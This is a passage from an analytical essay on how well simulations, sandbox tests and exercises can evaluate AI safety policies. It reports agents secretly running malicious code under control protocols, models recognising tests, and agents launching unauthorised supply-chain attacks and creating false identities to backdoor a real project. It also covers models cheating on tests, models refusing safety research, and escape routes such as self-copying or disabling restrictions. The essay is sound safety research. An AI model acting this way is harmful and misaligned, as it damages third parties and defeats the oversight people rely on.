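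Policy models include sets of equations, like Bova and colleagues' model of testing, and agent-based models, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and react to each other. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes an agent-based "policy simulation laboratory" where users would change the costs or compliance requirements that simulated companies face, then look for side effects such as market concentration or companies that comply only for show. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that such models are valuable for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. That standard seems right, because simulated actors can take only the actions their programmers thought to include.

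Human exercises can expose a bad plan. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and resources were inadequate for one. However, the UK's Covid-19 inquiry later found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, so fixing every fault the exercise revealed might still have left it badly prepared for a coronavirus.

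Even a purely written exercise can be useful. Wasil and colleagues wrote scenarios about loss of control, the theft of a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees believe that their company's system threatens national security, but they don't know whom in government to contact. A hotline would fix this, and readers can see that it is missing without knowing how likely the scenario is.

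### Simulations that have compared safety policies

In *Ctrl-Z*, Bhatt, Rushing and colleagues (2025) compared policies for containing an AI agent that deliberately tries to do damage. They built 257 system administration tasks and set up an agent to secretly download and run malicious code while working on them. Their best policy asked the agent for new versions of its suspicious actions and reviewed its earlier steps. This cut the attack success rate from 58 to 7 per cent and reduced a harmless agent's performance by 5 per cent.

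The comparison has good construct validity only as a measure of how well these policies stop this attacker in these tasks. It assumes that the agent is malicious and has a particular goal. The researchers could not check the 7 per cent against real sabotage by AI agents, because no suitable record of such sabotage existed. The ranking of policies is more likely to hold elsewhere than the percentages, but a different attacker could change the ranking too.

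*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models played users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Rewarding regulators for doing their job led to effective regulation when users always trusted the system, but cooperation could break down when users' trust was conditional. The models also made more pessimistic choices than standard game theory predicts, and the results depended partly on which model was used. The researchers compared their results with theory, not with the behavior of real companies or regulators.

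The choice of model matters because a language-model exercise can measure either the models' own behavior or that of the people they simulate. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), language models play institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament under communist, socialist or federal rules. Another model scores the transcripts for failures of integrity. If governments plan to give AI agents this kind of authority, the exercise tests the agents themselves and has fairly good construct validity. It would be a much weaker test of how human officials behave under each system, since the models may be reproducing descriptions of communism from their training texts. Fukui's simulated residential facility has the same limitation.

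Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations that use language models and found that many studies checked only whether the output looked plausible. Comparing a simulation's predictions with real policies it had not seen would be a better check. But no AI policy has yet faced a catastrophe, so even a perfect match would not show whether those policies prevent one.

Generating more options doesn't remove this limit. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends using simulation early to compare many policies, with input from citizens and experts, and says simulation should never replace decision-makers.

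### How an unmeasured input can decide the winner

Even a simple and correct calculation can fail to identify the better policy. Policy A detects 95 per cent of failures, and people respond in 24 hours on average. Policy B detects only 70 per cent, but people respond in 2 hours. We assume that every timely response stops the harm and that both the response delay and the harm-onset window are exponential, so *t* is *w* / (*w* + *r*), as before. The share of failures contained is then:

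**Policy A: 0.95 × *w* / (*w* + 24)**

**Policy B: 0.70 × *w* / (*w* + 2)**

The two are equal at *w* = 59.6 hours, so B is better if harm takes less than about 60 hours to begin on average, and A is better if it takes longer.

| Average time until harm begins | Contained under A | Contained under B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 19% | 53% |
| 24 hours | 48% | 65% |
| 60 hours | 68% | 68% |
| 1 week | 83% | 69% |
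| 30 days | 92% | 70% |

A researcher could simulate a million incidents with a 24-hour window and find, with almost no statistical error, that policy B does better by 17 percentage points. But the simulation assumes the 24-hour window and provides no evidence for it. If the window is actually a week, relying on this result would mean choosing the wrong policy.

The crossover also depends on the shape of the distributions. If A always takes exactly 24 hours, B always takes exactly 2 and the window is still exponential, the crossover moves from 60 hours to 72. If the window also has a fixed length, the crossover is at 24 hours. The average window can also be misleading. If half of failures cause harm after 6 hours on average and the other half after 30 days, B contains 61 per cent of them and A contains 55 per cent, even though the overall average of about 15 days seems to favour A.

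The window may also shrink as models improve. In AISI's Zero Energy test, successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. As an illustration, treating these times as the medians of exponentially distributed harm-onset windows gives means of about 61 and 22 hours. Policies A and B then perform almost equally against the older model, but B does clearly better against the newer one, containing 64 per cent of failures compared with A's 46 per cent. The agents started inside the network and faced no human defenders, so these figures are not estimates for a real attack. The comparison does show how quickly a policy choice could go out of date as models improve.

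### What happens when a model recognises a test

Unlike a car in a crash test, an agent in a sandbox test may realise that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those where a model might resist shutdown. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* adds that researchers found these suspicions by examining the model's internal activity. The model had not written them in its reasoning, so anyone reading only the transcripts would have missed them.

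Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when it thinks the situation is real and 2 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 29 per cent of runs, the measured rate is 7.7 per cent, fairly close to the real rate of 10 per cent. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of runs, the measured rate is 3.6 per cent, about a third of the real rate. A test could also overstate the real rate, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may take actions it would otherwise avoid.

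Making the environment more realistic is hard. AISI reported in April 2026 that an open-source agent in its sandbox had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures.

Tests can also fail to measure the intended behaviour. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes cheated on cybersecurity tests by taking prohibited or out-of-scope actions. A high score may therefore reflect cheating instead of skill at the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage. But two often refused to do safety research, and a test can't show whether a model would sabotage work it refuses to start.

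OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states a similar limit. The company amended the card six days after publication to explain that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Two AISI studies that cannot be compared directly

AISI studied unauthorised attacks by AI agents in a full simulation and, by accident, on the real internet. The second study might seem to offer a way to check the first.

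The simulation tested whether agents would attack software outside the scope of a security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

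AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute gave agents a task on a simulated network but left them connected to the real internet so they could download tools. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

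| | Simulated study | Live-internet test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To look for unauthorised attacks | To measure skill at a hacking task |
| What AISI counted | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | Unsanctioned actions of several kinds |
| Main result | 29.2%, 6.3% and 0% for three OpenAI models | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Completed supply-chain attacks | In 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs | None |

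The 8 per cent figure (10 of 122) does not show that agents misbehave less on the real internet than in the simulation, because the two studies counted different things and mostly reported on different models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 live actions and is absent from the simulated results.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with published results in both studies. In the live test, it took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model registered accounts with several internet services and exposed a malicious server to the internet. It attempted no supply-chain attack, so it scored zero out of 35 on the simulated study's measure. Even if the runs were independent, that score is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, so the live test is too small to confirm or contradict the 6.3 per cent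 found in simulation.

The live runs were also not independent. One agent left its account details and written instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that the two models' totals of 17 and 2 actions are counts, not rates, because nobody has shown that AISI tested the models under matching conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond its scope as the only way to solve the task.

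The instructions affect what counts as disobedience. OpenAI says the live test's prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it did not specifically tell the agents to avoid using the internet for attacks or deceiving people. Some of the 19 actions may therefore show bad judgement about an unstated limit more than disobedience.

The 29.2 per cent rate in the simulated study depends on how AISI simulated the supervisor as well as on the model. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. A real supervisor might have said no, but the simulated one automatically replied that Astra should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

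AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of that study, but later experiments complicate this explanation. AISI repeatedly replayed part of the July incident to Mythos 5 and edited the summary to say the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model's attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then carried on, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. A model's statement that it believed it was in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would have behaved better otherwise.

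When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This comparison is much fairer than the original counts because each model faced similar conditions. But the 83 per cent rate applies only once an agent has reached that point, and most runs never did. The replays were also simulations, and the model may have suspected that they were.

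Anthropic has described four incidents in which an outside company testing Claude told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. The incidents provide rare evidence of how an agent acts on the real internet when it has been told it is in a simulation, but they also harmed the organisations that Claude attacked.

### Whether a model of extinction could be both realistic and solvable

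Researchers can observe real AI systems in sandbox tests, but they have to rely more on theory to study human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether any theoretical model could help. They consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Without taking a position on whether it is true, they set out a typical argument for it and identify what a model would need to test each premise.

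- **People will specify their values imperfectly**, because it is hard to define concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" in physical terms. A model can't test this if it takes such concepts as given, for example by letting the AI choose between an action labelled "help" and one labelled "harm".
- **An imperfect goal gives an AI system reasons to disrupt its environment**, because it can use almost anything as a resource. A model therefore has to let the system take apart nearly everything. A virtual conference centre full of furniture that nobody can break would not do.
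- **Extreme disruption would kill everyone**, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. The model needs an outcome that represents extinction, which most existing test environments lack.
- **Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough system.** It might work through people or organisations, make copies of itself, disable the restriction, or do something its designers did not foresee. The model must leave at least one of these routes open.

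Kovarik and colleagues add two general conditions. First, the model's designers must have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy. Chess, for instance, is not a good model of a war between medieval kingdoms. Second, to prove anything, experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world.

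Each feature that makes a model informative about extinction also seems to make it harder to solve. Running experiments instead might require building increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger under study. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

If they are right, a policy could succeed in a simulation because the simulation was too simple. Suppose a policy blocks all ten escape routes in a model. It might still fail to block an eleventh that the model omits. A model detailed enough to include routes that nobody has listed may be too complex to solve.

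One of several good replies is that scientists can learn from models they cannot solve. Kovarik and colleagues agree that an environment that fails only the solvability condition could still be useful for experiments. Researchers can run agents in it and see what happens, though they can't prove that a more capable agent would do no worse.

Researchers can also study the premises separately, which Kovarik and colleagues allow for. Testing whether an agent can escape a sandbox, or whether people can define a goal without loopholes, does not require a model of extinction. This seems the most promising reply, because many safety policies target one step of the argument. For example, a policy that restricts an agent's network access is worth testing on its own. The separate answers would be harder to combine into an overall probability, since a system that is good at finding loopholes in its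 goal may also be good at escaping.

The hypothesis also concerns unlimited optimisation, which may never be possible. A regulator choosing rules for the next few years needs to know about systems that might exist in that time. Finally, the claim that an informative model must be too complex is a judgement, not a theorem, and somebody may find a simpler one. These replies allow for plenty of policy testing, but none of them provides a way to calculate the chance of extinction.

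### Human experts and language models in the same crisis

If language models behaved like human experts in a crisis, researchers could use them to simulate the same crisis thousands of times for little money. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) tested whether they do. In teams, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models received the same scenario and choices.

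The models and the experts agreed considerably at a general level but differed significantly on individual actions. The models' choices also depended on which model was used and on whether it chose directly or first wrote a discussion between imaginary team members. Those discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Describing the players as extreme pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, although such people would presumably behave very differently.

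That last result is especially bad for policy testing, because a safety policy often has to work when one official is reckless or a company's executives disagree. A simulation that produces the same decision whoever is in charge won't reveal that a policy fails under particular people. General agreement with experts is not enough either, because one unusual action could decide whether a crisis becomes a catastrophe.

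Other studies have no human players for comparison. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play countries in conflict simulations and found that all five models tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models played leaders in nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. These results are good reasons not to give such models control of weapons. But without human teams in the same games, we cannot tell how much of the escalation comes from the models rather than the scenario.

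Even the expert comparison tests only whether models imitate people in an exercise, and people may behave differently in an actual crisis. Agreement between the models and the experts would increase confidence in the models as substitutes for human players, but not in the exercise itself.

### A preparedness index that met a real pandemic

Covid-19 gave researchers a rare chance to test measures of detection and response against a later catastrophe. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, months before the pandemic, scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on other factors such as the strength of their health systems. The index was an assessment, not a simulation, but the same problem of external validity applies to it.

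The United States had the highest overall score, 83.5 out of 100, and the highest score for detection. The United Kingdom came second overall and first for rapid response. Both countries then suffered heavy losses. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with the early results of 36 wealthy countries and concluded that it had not predicted how well they would respond.

Haider and colleagues (2020) measured detection more directly, by how long each country took to confirm its first case. They found that the index had very little predictive value for this delay. The risk of importing cases from China explained much more, because cases arrived earlier in countries with close travel links and so were found earlier. The index was also a poor predictor of recorded deaths per million people, while the share of the population aged 65 or over was a strong one.

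But recorded deaths were a flawed way to judge the index. Suppose one country has 1,000 Covid deaths per million people and records 90 per cent of them, while another has 2,000 and records 30 per cent. The official figures are 900 and 600, so the country with half as many deaths looks worse because it was better at detecting them.

Later studies tried to correct for this and reached different results. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021, allowing for age and other differences. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Countries with higher trust in government and in other people had fewer infections. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) also adjusted for age but used excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number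 expected in normal times. They found that it was lower in countries with higher preparedness scores.

The 2023 result is a good reason not to call the index useless, but it isn't conclusive. Some of its authors had helped produce the index, and better-prepared countries differ from others in many ways that could also affect mortality. The two studies also used different outcomes, and an index might be a poor predictor of how many people catch a disease but still help predict how many die.

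This kind of test would be much harder for AI. Researchers had almost 200 countries facing the same disease, and after three years they still disagreed about whether the scores were meaningful. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a catastrophe might involve only one of them. The index also scored capacity, but the outcome depended partly on whether leaders used that capacity. OpenAI had a similar gap between capacity and its use in June 2026, when its monitor detected agents scanning a network and staff let the run continue.

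### Refutation, sensitive inputs and rehearsal

Simulation is most convincing when it shows that a policy fails. If a safety plan relies on telling agents which systems are out of scope, a single realistic run in which an agent understands the instruction and attacks one anyway shows that instructions alone are not enough. The developer does not need to know how common the behaviour is before adding another safeguard. But the simulation has to be fair, because an attack that happened only because the prompt was faulty does not show that the policy fails.

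A simulation can also show which measurement is worth making. In the comparison between policies A and B, raising A's detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent moves the crossover only from about 60 to 49 hours. If nobody knows whether harm takes six hours or a month to begin, measuring that window might settle which policy is better, but further work on the detector will not.

Srivastava provides a script that reproduces every number in his invented refund example. Others can use it to check the arithmetic and see what happens when they change an input, but reproducing the numbers doesn't validate the inputs.

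Rehearsal needs the least theoretical support, because its purpose is partly to change what people do. A drill can reveal that the person authorised to shut down a data centre is asleep, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. The organisation can fix these problems immediately, then run the drill again to see whether people respond faster.

Unlike these uses, estimating the probability of catastrophe requires catastrophes to be as frequent in the simulation as in the real world, and nobody has a way to check that they are. As with tail loss, the estimate depends mostly on cases missing from the data. Suppose a policy survives 10,000 independent simulated incidents. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate under those conditions is below 0.03 per cent. But if 1 per cent of real incidents are of a kind the simulation leaves out, and half of those end in catastrophe, the real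 rate is at least 0.5 per cent, more than 16 times the bound. Running another million simulations would tighten the bound, but the real rate would still be at least 0.5 per cent.
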